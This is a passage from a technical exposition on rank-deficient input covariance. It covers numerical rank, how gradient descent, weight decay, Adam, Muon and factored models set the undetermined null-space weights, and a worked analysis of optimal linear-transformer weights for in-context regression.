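| MNIST | 784 | 86 | 153 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 98 | 216 |

Melamed and colleagues present these numbers as evidence that low-dimensional data arise in practice. Their theorems make the stronger assumption that the data lie exactly on a linear subspace. In MNIST, the 631 components beyond the first 153 share the last 5% of the variance. At least 65 of these have zero variance because of the blank pixels, but the percentages do not show how many of the others do too. In the running example with ε = 0.01, the first component holds 99% of the variance, yet the covariance has full rank and the best weights are unique.

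A direction with a small share of the variance can still matter to the task. If the target in that example were 10s instead of 5t, it would depend entirely on the component with 1% of the variance.

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, plot the eigenvalues for CIFAR-10 pixels, for text that a language model has turned into vectors, and for spectrograms of bird sounds. In all three, the eigenvalues drop sharply at first and then spread almost evenly over a very large range on a logarithmic scale. Mao and colleagues call such data "sloppy". *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) summarises results by Levi and Oz, who likewise find a few large eigenvalues followed by a decaying bulk in several datasets. Such a spectrum has no obvious gap separating the directions that matter from the rest.

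### Numerical rank

A computer usually can't determine the exact rank of a covariance matrix, because rounding turns zeros into tiny non-zero numbers. Instead, people count the eigenvalues above some threshold and call this count the *numerical rank*. *Linear Distance Metric Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) states the standard result behind this method. The size of an error matrix is the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. If that size is less than δ, adding the error to a matrix moves each singular value by less than δ. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, so a computed eigenvalue below δ may have a true value of zero.

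When the spectrum has no gap, the count depends heavily on the threshold. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) uses synthetic inputs with 200 coordinates whose eigenvalues each equal the previous one times e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. All 200 are positive, so the exact rank is 200, but the smallest is about 10⁻⁴³ times the largest. Counting the eigenvalues above a given fraction of the largest gives:

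| Threshold, relative to the largest eigenvalue | Numerical rank |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 14 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 24 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 74 |

The result also depends on whether the threshold applies to the covariance or to the data matrix. The eigenvalues of XᵀX are the squares of the singular values of X, so a relative threshold of 10⁻⁵ on the singular values corresponds to 10⁻¹⁰ on the eigenvalues. In this example, one choice gives 47 and the other gives 24.

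The choice of units can also make the input covariance nearly degenerate. A length with variance 1 in metres has variance 10⁻⁶ in kilometres. If the only other input is independent of it and has variance 1, the covariance has exact rank 2 in either unit, but at a relative threshold of 10⁻⁵ its numerical rank is 2 in metres and 1 in kilometres.

Preprocessing can hide degeneracy. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (2020) crops the MNIST images to 20 × 20 pixels and shrinks them to 4 × 4, partly because the low variance of the border pixels makes the covariance hard to work with numerically. *Fast Swap-Based Element Selection for Multiplication-Free Dimension Reduction* (2026) keeps all 784 pixels but adds 10⁻⁵ times the largest eigenvalue to each diagonal entry of the covariance. This raises every eigenvalue by the same amount, so the matrix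 has full rank even though the data still include the blank pixels.

A numerical rank is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the threshold, the number of examples, the numerical precision, and any centring, rescaling or other change to the data. Publishing the whole spectrum is better, because readers can then apply a threshold that suits their question. For example, a reader who wants to know which weights could move by 10 without raising the squared error by more than 0.01 should look for eigenvalues below 0.0001. Estimating the weights to within a standard deviation of 0.1, from 1,000 examples with noise of variance 1, requires every eigenvalue to be at least 0.1.

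## What training does to the weights that the data do not determine

A training run ends with a definite value for every weight, even when the data leave part of the weights undetermined. In a linear predictor trained by gradient descent, that part keeps its initial value. Weight decay shrinks it towards zero, and Adam, a widely used optimiser, can also change it.

### Why gradient descent never changes the null component

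Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Take the loss on one example to be half the squared error, ½(wᵀx − y)². The half changes no minimiser and saves a factor of 2 later. The gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, is

(wᵀx − y)x.

The bracketed term is the prediction error, a single number, so the gradient is a multiple of the input. Mean-zero inputs are all perpendicular to the null space of Σ, so a step along an input changes the weights only within the data subspace and leaves their null component unchanged. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) computes each step from one example or a small batch, so it also adds only multiples of inputs to the weights.

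By the chain rule, the gradient of any other loss that depends on the weights only through the prediction is also a number times x. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) extends the argument to every method that computes its next weights by scaling and adding gradients and earlier weights. These methods include SGD with momentum, Nesterov's accelerated method and conjugate gradients.

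If the inputs have a non-zero mean, the directions in which gradient descent cannot change the weights are those in the null space of the second-moment matrix. An intercept counts as one more weight, on an input that is always 1. In the example with three colours, gradient descent starting from zero would therefore end at the last row of the table, with intercept 3.75 and weights −1.75, 1.25 and 4.25.

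### Where gradient descent ends up

Averaged over the input distribution, the gradient is Σw − E[xy]. With step size η, each step is

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η(Σwₖ − E[xy]).

Let w* = Σ⁺E[xy], the minimum-norm solution. Since Σw* = E[xy], subtracting w* from both sides gives

wₖ₊₁ − w* = (I − ηΣ)(wₖ − w*),

where I is the identity matrix. Along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the distance from w* by 1 − ηλ. In the null space λ is zero, the factor is 1, and nothing changes. In every other direction the factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, provided that η is positive and below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The distance then shrinks to zero, and the weights converge to

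(null component of w₀) + Σ⁺E[xy].

*On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (Gruber and Avron, 2024) proves this for a data matrix of any rank, under the same condition on the step size.

In the running example the non-zero eigenvalue is 5, so η must be below 0.4. With η = 0.1, each step halves the distance:

| Step | Start at (0, 0) | Start at (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | (2.5, 0) |
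| 2 | (0.75, 1.5) | (2.75, 0.5) |
| 3 | (0.875, 1.75) | (2.875, 0.75) |
| Limit | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |

The two models make identical predictions at every step of training, and their weights differ by (2, −1) throughout.

Gradient descent therefore reaches the minimum-norm solution only if the initial weights have no null component, as when they are all zero. In general, gradient descent and SGD find the solution closest to the starting point (Wu, Braverman and colleagues, 2020, *Direction Matters*). A start at (1, 0) ends at (1.8, 1.6), the nearest point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Gruber and Avron point out that someone who chooses the starting point can select any solution. For example, a start at (−2, 1) ends at (−1, 3).

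People usually start training from random weights. If these are independent with mean zero and variance s², the squared length of their null component averages (d − r)s², and training without weight decay leaves this component unchanged. The weights on MNIST's 65 blank pixels, for example, would be the same random numbers after training as before. Two runs with different random starts can therefore converge to identical predictions with different weights. Their final weights then differ by exactly the difference between their initial null components.

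### Slow directions and early stopping

The factor 1 − ηλ also sets the speed of learning. When ηλ is small, halving the distance from w* along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ takes about 0.69/(ηλ) steps. A larger η would speed this up, but the largest eigenvalue limits η, so when the eigenvalues are widely spread, learning is slow along directions with small nonzero eigenvalues.

The inputs are again t(1, 2) + s(2, −1), where s has variance ε, and the targets are 5t. The input covariance has eigenvalues 5 and 5ε, and the best weights are (1, 2) for every positive ε. The next table shows gradient descent from (2, −1) with η = 0.1.

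| ε | Steps to halve the distance along (2, −1) | Weights after 100 steps | Weights after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1.00, 2.00) | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 0.01 | 138 | (2.21, 1.39) | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 0.0001 | 13,900 | (2.99, 1.00) | (2.21, 1.39) |
| 0.000001 | 1.4 million | (3.00, 1.00) | (2.99, 1.00) |
| 0 | Never | (3.00, 1.00) | (3.00, 1.00) |

After k steps, the weights' components along directions with eigenvalues far below 1/(ηk) are still close to their initial values. In a run of 100 steps, an eigenvalue of 0.0005 is in practice zero. This has little effect on the loss. At ε = 0.0001, the weights (2.99, 1.00) have an expected squared error of only 0.0025, so the loss curve looks flat long before the weights settle.

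Stopping early can also help by limiting how much noise the weights fit. With 1,000 examples and noise of variance 1, the least-squares estimate along (2, −1) had a standard deviation of 1.4 at ε = 0.0001, and most of that variation is noise that a full run would eventually fit. A run that starts from zero and stops after 100 steps covers about 0.5% of the distance to that estimate, so it fits about 0.5% of the noise. It would also fit only about 0.5% of any real dependence of the targets on that direction.

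With larger steps, SGD can learn low-variance directions before high-variance ones. Wu and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular inputs, (2, 0) and (0, 1), and zero targets. At a step size of 0.275, one pass of full gradient descent multiplies the first weight's error by −0.1 and the second's by 0.725. SGD takes a separate step for each example, and one pass multiplies the same errors by −1.2 and 0.45. The first weight therefore overshoots by more on each pass and can converge only after the step size is reduced. By then, SGD has already fitted the second weight. If training stops soon afterwards, the remaining error is in the high-variance direction for SGD and in the low-variance direction for gradient descent. Both methods still leave the null component unchanged.

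### Weight decay and ridge regression

Weight decay adds a pull towards zero. In its simplest form it adds (α/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of w and α the decay strength. The step becomes

wₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηα)wₖ − η(Σwₖ − E[xy]).

The last term has no null component, so each step multiplies the null component by 1 − ηα. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the factor is 0.999. In the running example, the weights start at (2, −1) and reach (2.81, 1.09) after 100 steps, (1.73, 1.63) after 1,000 and approximately (1, 2) after 10,000. After a short run with weak decay, the weights retain most of their initial null component.

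The weights converge to the minimiser of the penalised loss, which statisticians call the *ridge regression* solution:

(Σ + αI)⁻¹E[xy] = (1/(λ₁ + α))u₁u₁ᵀE[xy] + … + (1/(λᵣ + α))uᵣuᵣᵀE[xy].

Ridge regression adds α to every eigenvalue of Σ, which makes the matrix invertible. E[xy] has no component along the null directions, so the ridge solution has none either, for any positive α. As α goes to zero, 1/(λ + α) tends to 1/λ for each nonzero eigenvalue λ, and the ridge solution tends to the minimum-norm solution, Σ⁺E[xy]. In the running example, the ridge solution is (5/(5 + α))(1, 2), which is (0.83, 1.67) at α = 1 and (0.998, 1.996) at α = 0.01.

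When α = 0, gradient descent never changes the initial null component of the weights. Any positive α shrinks that component toward zero, halving it about every 0.69/(ηα) steps.

Ridge regression also shrinks the weights along directions in which the inputs vary. It multiplies the least-squares value along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by λ/(λ + α), which is close to 1 when λ is much larger than α and close to 0 when λ is much smaller. Stopping gradient descent after k steps, with learning rate η and weights that start at zero, has a similar effect, with 1/(ηk) in place of α.

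### Optimisers that rescale each coordinate

*Sign descent* moves every weight by the same amount at each step and uses only the sign of each slope to choose the direction. In the running example, the gradient at (0, 0) is a negative multiple of (1, 2). Gradient descent therefore moves along (1, 2), but sign descent moves along (1, 1), which is outside the data subspace. At (m, m) the prediction is 3mt, which equals 5t when m = 5/3. If its step size shrinks to zero slowly enough, sign descent ends at (5/3, 5/3), whose null component is (2/3, −1/3).

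The weights started with no component in the null space of the input covariance, and the data added none. The component they have after training comes from the choice of coordinates in which the optimiser takes signs.

AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam divide each coordinate of the gradient by the square root of a running total or average of that coordinate's past squares, and Adam also uses momentum. Let X be the data matrix, y the vector of targets, and sign(Xᵀy) the vector of signs (1, −1 or 0) of the entries of Xᵀy. Wilson and colleagues prove that if the predictions X sign(Xᵀy) equal cy for some number c, all three methods, started from zero, converge to the solution proportional to sign(Xᵀy).

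The proof is by induction. Suppose the weights so far have all been multiples of sign(Xᵀy). By the assumption, their predictions are multiples of y, so every gradient is a multiple of Xᵀy. The running root-mean-square of each gradient coordinate is then proportional to the absolute value of that entry of Xᵀy. Dividing by it leaves only the sign, so the next step is again a multiple of sign(Xᵀy).

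In the running example, Xᵀy is a positive multiple of (1, 2), so its sign vector is (1, 1). Used as weights, that vector predicts 3t, which is 3/5 of the target 5t, so the lemma applies and the three methods end at (5/3, 5/3), as sign descent does. The proof leaves out the small constant that software adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. RMSProp and Adam use running averages, so once recent gradients are much smaller than that constant, their divisors are nearly equal across weights and their steps are almost parallel to gradient descent's. AdaGrad's running total never shrinks, so its divisors stay unequal.

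When the condition of the lemma fails, no general formula for Adam's solution is known. A simpler case is a fixed *preconditioner* Γ, a matrix that replaces the single step size. *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a positive-definite Γ and a start at zero, the limit is the perfect predictor with the smallest wᵀΓ⁻¹w. If Γ is diagonal with entries 1 and ½, the path from zero runs along (1, 1) and ends at (5/3, 5/3). Changing the 1 to a 3 moves the endpoint to (3, 1). The paper also proves that, for any given solution, some Γ leads to it, so knowing only that an optimiser minimises some norm of this kind does not narrow down which solution it finds.

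Changing an input's units works like a diagonal preconditioner, so the weights that gradient descent reaches also depend on the units. If x₂ were recorded in a unit twice as large, the inputs would be t(1, 1), and gradient descent from zero would end at (2.5, 2.5). Converted back to the original units, those weights are (2.5, 1.25), whereas training in the original units gives (1, 2).

Input coordinates that are always zero are an exception. The gradient for their weights is zero at every step, and it stays zero when Adam divides it by a positive number. Without weight decay, Adam therefore doesn't change the weights on MNIST's blank pixels, and neither does gradient descent. Adam can change a null component only where the null direction mixes several coordinates, as with a household's income, expenses and savings.

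When a weight receives no gradient from the data, the effect of weight decay depends on how the software applies it. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its gradient, αw, by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the weight at first shrinks by about η per step whatever the value of α. Decoupled weight decay skips this division and multiplies the weight by 1 − ηα at each step. For a weight of 0.05 with η = 0.001 and α = 0.01, the first step removes about 2% of the weight if the penalty is in the loss and 0.001% if the decay is decoupled.

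When the null space comes from a shortage of examples, these choices can affect predictions on ordinary new data. Wilson and colleagues construct a classification task with labels 1 and −1. One feature equals the label, and two others are always 1. Each example also has private features that appear in no other example, one if its label is 1 and five if it is −1. When most training examples are positive, AdaGrad gives the first three features the same positive weight τ. The private features of a new example with label y still have zero weight, so its score is τ(y + 2), which is positive for both labels, and AdaGrad classifies every new example as positive. The minimum-norm solution makes no errors on new examples as long as the training set has more than one positive example for every three negative ones.

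Batch size can also affect the learned weights, even with the same optimiser. *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies classifiers whose weights grow without limit during training, so it compares the directions of the weights rather than their end points. On 10 random points in 50 dimensions, Adam using the full dataset at each step approached the direction that maximises the smallest score for a given largest weight. Using one example at a time, Adam approached a different direction, closer to the one gradient descent favours, which maximises the smallest score for a given length of w. In the running example, batch size makes no difference because every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2).

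### Muon and rotation

Muon is an optimiser for weight matrices. Consider a linear layer with weight matrix W. The gradient of half its squared error is G = E[(Wx − y)xᵀ], and each row of G is a weighted average of inputs. The singular value decomposition writes G as

G = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …,

where each σ is positive, the a's are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the b's. Muon replaces every σ with 1, after averaging G over recent steps. Since bᵢ = Gᵀaᵢ/σᵢ, each b is a combination of the rows of G and lies in the data subspace. The rows of Muon's update are combinations of the b's, so Muon never changes the null component.

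In practice, Muon approximates this update with a short iteration that multiplies the averaged gradient on the left by other matrices. This only recombines the gradient's rows, so the conclusion still holds apart from rounding. With a single output, Muon divides the averaged gradient by its length. Starting from zero, the weights move along (1, 2) and, if the steps shrink appropriately, end at (1, 2).

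*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) argues that any optimiser whose update rule is rotation-equivariant and uses only the current gradient produces updates with no null component. A rule is *rotation-equivariant* if rotating or reflecting the gradient rotates or reflects the update in the same way. The argument uses the reflection that reverses every null direction and leaves the data subspace unchanged. The gradient has no null component, so the reflection does not change it, and the update must also stay the same. But by equivariance, the reflection reverses the update's null component. That component therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero.

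Adam is equivariant under sign changes and reorderings of the coordinates, but not under general rotations, because squaring each coordinate and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Reversing a coordinate that is always zero is one of these sign changes, which is why Adam does not change that coordinate's weight.

The optimizers Singh lists build their updates from combinations of gradient rows, so the updates stay in the data subspace. The list includes gradient descent (with or without momentum), Muon, Shampoo, and "scalar-Adam". Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients, and scalar-Adam is a version of Adam that divides all coordinates by one shared number. The reflection argument does not directly cover the methods that use past gradients as well as the current one, but the argument from gradient rows does. Vaswani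 and colleagues prove that AdaGrad and Adam also stay in the data subspace if they use a full matrix instead of a separate divisor for each coordinate.

Singh's paper, however, is about rotating the hidden coordinates between two factors of a matrix. Like the other redundancies between consecutive linear layers, such a rotation preserves outputs on every input, not just those in the data subspace. The reflection argument applies to both cases. Singh's experiments measure what happens to products of matrices, where even gradient descent no longer guarantees that the null component stays frozen.

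### When a linear map is stored as a product

Suppose a model computes p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ and then multiplies the result by a number q to get its prediction. The prediction is still linear in x, with weights w = qp, but training adjusts p and q separately. The gradient with respect to p is q(wᵀx − y)x, a multiple of the input, so the null component of p stays fixed. The null component of w is q times that of p, so it changes whenever q does.

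*Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (Min, Tarmoun and colleagues, 2021) analyses the general case under *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. The analysis uses a quantity that training conserves, which here is q² minus the squared length of p's projection onto the data subspace. If training starts with q = 1 and p = (2, −1), the projection is zero, so the conserved value is 1. At the end of training, q times the projection must be (1, 2), so the projection has squared length 5/q². Solving q² − 5/q² = 1 gives q ≈ 1.67, and the final weights are (1, 2) + 1.67(2, −1). The table shows this start and three others.

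| Initial q | Initial p | Initial w | Final w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (4.34, 0.33) |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | (2, −1) | (3.24, 0.88) |
| 0 | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (2.85, 1.08) |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Ordinary gradient descent on w would take the first two starts to (3, 1) and the last two to (1, 2). In the product model, the result depends on how the initial weights are split between p and q. From the third start, w begins with no null component and acquires one during training. At the fourth, both gradients are zero, so the weights never change.

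Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune language models, resembles the third start. It keeps a weight matrix fixed and trains an added product BA, where B starts at zero and A does not. Gradient descent leaves any null component in the rows of A unchanged, and that component enters the product as B grows. Gradient descent on the full matrix would not add such a component.

Min and colleagues show that training reaches the minimum-norm solution if the first layer starts with no null component and the loss converges to its minimum. Setting up such a start requires knowing the null space, but a wide enough hidden layer approximates the result. With h hidden units and initial weights drawn independently with variance 1/h, their bound on the distance to the minimum-norm solution holds with high probability and falls as 1/√h. Each entry of the initial product of the layers' weight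 matrices is a sum of h random terms that largely cancel, so the product starts near zero.

Products can also lead to solutions that are far from minimum-norm and better as a result. Singh tested nine optimisers on *matrix sensing*, which means recovering an unknown matrix from weighted sums of its entries. The matrix was 40 × 40 and had rank 3, and each optimiser was given 462 random measurements of this kind. The measurements serve as the inputs and leave 1,138 of the matrix's 1,600 dimensions free. Every run fitted the measurements almost perfectly, so the fitted matrices differed almost entirely in their null components.

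The model was a product of two 40 × 40 matrices with very small initial entries. The recovery error is the distance from the true matrix divided by the true matrix's size, averaged over three runs.

| Optimiser | Rotation-equivariant? | Recovery error |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.000 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.131 |
| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.201 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.286 |
| Lion | No | 0.425 |
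| Signum (sign descent with momentum) | No | 0.445 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.527 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.543 |
| Adam | No | 0.573 |

For comparison, gradient descent from zero on the 1,600 entries themselves would find the minimum-norm matrix, which is the projection of the true matrix onto the span of 462 random measurements. Its error would be about √(1,138/1,600), or 0.84. Gradient descent on the factors does much better because the target has rank 3 and the method tends towards low rank. When the factors start small, it grows the strongest components of their product first. Adam weakens this ordering because its separate divisors give weak components large steps.

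Equivariance does not explain the whole ranking. Singh chose each optimiser's step size by its recovery error, which requires knowing the true matrix. When the step size was instead chosen to fit the measurements fastest, Muon moved out of its group. In larger problems Shampoo often did worse than Adam, and Signum recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its step size decreased slowly enough. A variant of Adam that restores equivariance but keeps different step sizes for different rows closed only about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam.

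Unfinished training does not explain Adam's different solution either. On four satellite and aerial images with many colour bands, Singh reduced the step size a thousandfold and compared the fitted matrices at equal training loss. As the step size shrank, Scalar-Adam's matrix moved steadily closer to gradient descent's, but Adam's stopped getting closer when its distance from gradient descent's was still hundreds to thousands of times the distance between two gradient-descent runs with different step sizes.

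The same effect appears in transformers, whose attention heads score pairs of tokens using a product of two matrices, W_QᵀW_K. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two transformers in each pair initially differed only by a rotation of W_Q and W_K that cancels in the product, so they computed the same function. Under SGD and scalar-Adam, they continued to do so, apart from rounding error. Under Adam, their outputs differed after one step, and by the end of training the relative distance between their products W_QᵀW_K was 56%.

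## A worked case: linear transformers trained on in-context regression

In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. In *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024) study a simplified transformer that does this for linear regression and prove which weights minimise its loss. When the input covariance is rank-deficient, infinitely many weight settings minimise the loss, and they all make the same predictions on every prompt that could appear in training.

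### Regression inside a prompt

Each prompt contains M examples and a query. Example i consists of an input vector xᵢ with d coordinates and a label yᵢ. The query q is an input without a label, and the model has to predict the missing label. A new prompt arises in three steps:

1. Draw a weight vector w from a normal distribution with mean β* and covariance Ψ. This vector is the task.
2. Draw the M + 1 inputs independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance H.
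3. Label each input x with wᵀx plus noise of variance σ².

H is the input covariance, as Σ was in ordinary regression. The task w changes from prompt to prompt, but the transformer's weights stay the same. The loss is the squared error on the query's label, averaged over all possible prompts.

The prompt enters the model as a matrix with M + 1 columns. Column i has xᵢ on top and yᵢ below it. The last column has the query on top and a zero below it in place of the missing label. An attention layer computes a score for each pair of columns, then adds to each column a sum of values from the example columns, weighted by the scores. Standard transformers apply the softmax function to the scores before this weighting, so that they are positive and sum to one. *Linear self-attention* skips that step. The prediction is the number that replaces the zero.

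Suppose that the value from example i is its label yᵢ, and that its score against the query is qᵀΓxᵢ for some d-by-d matrix Γ. The prediction is then

qᵀΓa, where a = (1/M)(y₁x₁ + … + y_Mx_M).

One step of gradient descent gives the same prediction. The loss is half the mean squared error on the prompt's examples, as a function of a weight vector. Its gradient at zero is −a, so a step from zero with the preconditioner Γ in place of the step size ends at Γa, which gives the prediction qᵀΓa for the query. Zhang and colleagues credit this construction to von Oswald and colleagues (2023). Whether it shows that transformers "do gradient descent" is a separate question.

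Starting from zero is a disadvantage when the tasks share a non-zero mean β*. Zhang and colleagues prove that attention alone then has a loss at least 2β*ᵀHβ*/(3(M + 1)) higher than their *linear transformer block*, which adds a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) after the attention layer. The MLP here is two weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. It can add a fixed weighted sum of the query's coordinates to the prediction, which attention alone cannot do.

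They also trained a small GPT-2 model, with the usual nonlinearities, on prompts of 40 examples in 20 dimensions. When β* was 0, its loss was 0.003 with MLP layers and 0.024 without them. When every entry of β* was 10, its loss was 0.013 with MLP layers and 8.871 without them.

### One gradient step from a learned start

To describe what the block computes, Zhang and colleagues define a smaller model called *GD-β*. Its trainable parameters are a starting point β and a preconditioner Γ. For each prompt it takes one gradient step,

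β − Γ(1/M)Xᵀ(Xβ − y),

where the rows of X are the M example inputs and y lists their labels. The dot product of the result with q is the prediction.

Theorem 5.2 in the paper's February 2024 version gives all the optimal values of β and Γ. Let R be the symmetric square root of H, so that R² = H, and let R⁺ be its pseudo-inverse. Write tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and define

B = RΨR,

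Ω = ((M + 1)/M)B + ((tr(HΨ) + σ²)/M)I,

Γ* = ΨRΩ⁻¹R⁺.

The theorem then has these parts:

- The lowest loss that any GD-β model can reach is σ² + tr(B − B²Ω⁻¹).
- A model reaches it exactly when β = β* + v with Hv = 0, and Γ = Γ* + Z with HZH = 0.
- All these models are the same function on every prompt that the distribution can produce. If H has full rank, v and Z must be zero and the parameters are unique.

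The third part holds because the query and the example inputs are all in the range of H. This makes v drop out of the prediction, as in ordinary regression. The matrix Z enters only through products of the form qᵀZxᵢ. Since q = Hc and xᵢ = He for some vectors c and e, each product equals cᵀHZHe, which is zero.

The vectors v form a space of d − r dimensions, where r is the rank of H. To count the matrices Z, use the eigenvectors of H as coordinates. The condition HZH = 0 then forces an r-by-r block of Z to be zero and leaves the other entries free. The total number of free dimensions is

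(d − r) + (d² − r²).

With MNIST's dimensions, d = 784 and r = 719, this comes to 65 + 97,695 = 97,760. The inputs don't vary in about 8% of the directions, but about 16% of the dimensions of Γ are free. The share is larger because each entry of Γ pairs a direction of the query with a direction of the examples, and the entry has no effect if the inputs don't vary in at least one of them.

The proof separates the loss into parts that it can minimise one at a time.

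1. Averaging over tasks, inputs and noise gives the lowest loss stated above plus two terms that depend on the parameters. Neither term is ever negative.
2. One term is tr(DΩDᵀ), where D = RΓR − BΩ⁻¹. All the eigenvalues of Ω are positive, unless every task gives the same labels and there is no noise. So this term is zero only if D = 0.
3. D = 0 is a linear equation in Γ, and Γ* solves it. Any other solution differs from Γ* by a matrix Z with RZR = 0, which is equivalent to HZH = 0.
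4. The other term is (β − β*)ᵀRKR(β − β*), where K is a matrix that depends on Γ. Completing the square shows that the eigenvalues of K are never below 1/(M + 1). The term is therefore zero only if R(β − β*) = 0, which means that β − β* lies in the null space of H.

### Two optimal preconditioners

In this example, d = 2, H = diag(1, 0), Ψ = I, β* = 0, M = 8 and there is no noise, where diag(a, b) is the 2-by-2 matrix with a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every input has the form (u, 0), where u is a standard normal variable. Its label is w₁u, so the second coordinate of the task, w₂, never affects a label.

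This case is small enough to solve directly. Set β = 0, and let S be the average of u² over the eight examples. Then a = (w₁S, 0). For a query (q₁, 0), the prediction is Γ₁₁Sw₁q₁ and the correct label is w₁q₁. Since S averages 1 and S² averages 1 + 2/8 = 1.25, the expected squared error is

1 − 2Γ₁₁ + 1.25Γ₁₁².

Its minimum is 0.2, at Γ₁₁ = 0.8. The best Γ₁₁ is below 1 because S varies from prompt to prompt, and a smaller step reduces the effect of this variation.

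The theorem's formula gives the same number. Here Ω = diag(1.25, 0.125), so Ω⁻¹ = diag(0.8, 8). The factors R and R⁺ are both diag(1, 0), which removes the 8 and leaves Γ* = diag(0.8, 0). The data determine two of GD-β's six parameters in this example, β₁ = 0 and Γ₁₁ = 0.8, and leave the other four free.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, had already derived an optimal preconditioner for a single layer of linear attention, with noiseless labels and with tasks of mean zero and covariance I. Their preconditioner has the same eigenvectors as the input covariance. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ, its value is

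1 / (((M + 1)/M)λᵢ + (1/M)(λ₁ + … + λ_d)).

In the example, the formula gives 0.8 at the eigenvalue 1 and 8 at the eigenvalue 0, so the resulting preconditioner is diag(0.8, 8). The two preconditioners differ by Z = diag(0, 8). Since HZH = 0, both are optimal by Theorem 5.2.

As stated, Ahn and colleagues' theorem does not require the covariance to have full rank, and their formula stays finite at a zero eigenvalue as long as another eigenvalue is positive. They do assume full rank later, for transformers with several layers. The theorem gives a minimiser, up to rescaling, but not the others that exist when the covariance is rank-deficient.

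The two formulas agree whenever H has full rank, given the same assumptions about tasks and noise. If H = diag(1, ε) with ε above zero, both give the unique optimum. Its second diagonal entry is 7.27 at ε = 0.01 and 7.99 at ε = 0.0001, and it approaches 8 as ε shrinks to zero. At exactly zero, Ahn and colleagues' formula still gives 8, but Zhang and colleagues' formula gives 0 because it uses the pseudo-inverse.

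Even before that point, the two values give nearly the same loss. At ε = 0.01, replacing 7.27 with 0 raises the loss by only 0.0007, and at ε = 0.0001 by less than one ten-millionth. The increase shrinks with ε² because the entry matters only when the query and the examples both vary in the second coordinate.

Now let the inputs vary in both coordinates. Suppose the task is w = (3, 1), and a prompt has four examples at (1, 1), with label 4, and four at (1, −1), with label 2. Then a = (3, 1), and the gradient step ends at (2.4, 0) with one preconditioner and at (2.4, 8) with the other.

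| Query | Correct label | Prediction with diag(0.8, 0) | Prediction with diag(0.8, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 2.4 | 10.4 |

If both coordinates of every input are independent standard normal numbers, and tasks still have covariance I, the expected squared error is 1.28 with diag(0.8, 0) and 73.28 with diag(0.8, 8). The two models were equally good in training, but on these new inputs the first does better than a model that always predicts zero, which has an error of 2, and the second does much worse. The best preconditioner for these inputs, about 0.73 times the identity, has an error of about 0.55.

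The off-diagonal entries of Γ are also free. Γ₂₁ multiplies q₂a₁, so it affects predictions if only the query is off the line. Γ₁₂ multiplies q₁a₂, so it affects predictions if only the examples are off the line.

Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a useful value for Γ₂₁ when the coordinates of the task are correlated. Suppose that w₁ and w₂ still have variance 1 but their correlation is 0.5. Then Γ* has the rows (0.8, 0) and (0.4, 0). Given examples on the line and a query at (0, 1), it predicts 0.4a₁, using information from the examples about w₁ to estimate w₂. More generally, if examples stay in the data subspace, Γ* minimises the expected error of a GD-β model started at β* for queries in any direction. But queries outside the data subspace never occur in training, so Γ* and diag(0.8, 0) have the same training loss.

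### The whole transformer block

GD-β has only the parameters β and Γ, whereas the block has six weight matrices: four in the attention layer and two in the MLP. Its prediction depends on them only through certain entries of their products. Call these entries g, b and u (vectors), V (a d-by-d matrix) and c (a number). If p is the average squared label in the prompt, the prediction is

gᵀq + (bᵀ(XᵀX/M) + caᵀ)Vq + (bᵀa + cp)uᵀq.

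Setting g = β, b = −β, c = 1, V = Γᵀ and u = 0 turns this into the GD-β prediction, so the block can compute anything that GD-β can. Theorem 5.3 shows that the block's additional freedom does not lower the loss, provided that the matrix RΨ^½ has rank at least 2, where Ψ^½ is the symmetric square root of Ψ. Under that condition, a block is optimal exactly when

- c is not zero and Hu = 0,
- g = β* plus a vector in the null space of H,
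- b = −cβ* plus a vector in the null space of H, and
- cV is the transpose of Γ* plus a matrix Z with HZH = 0.

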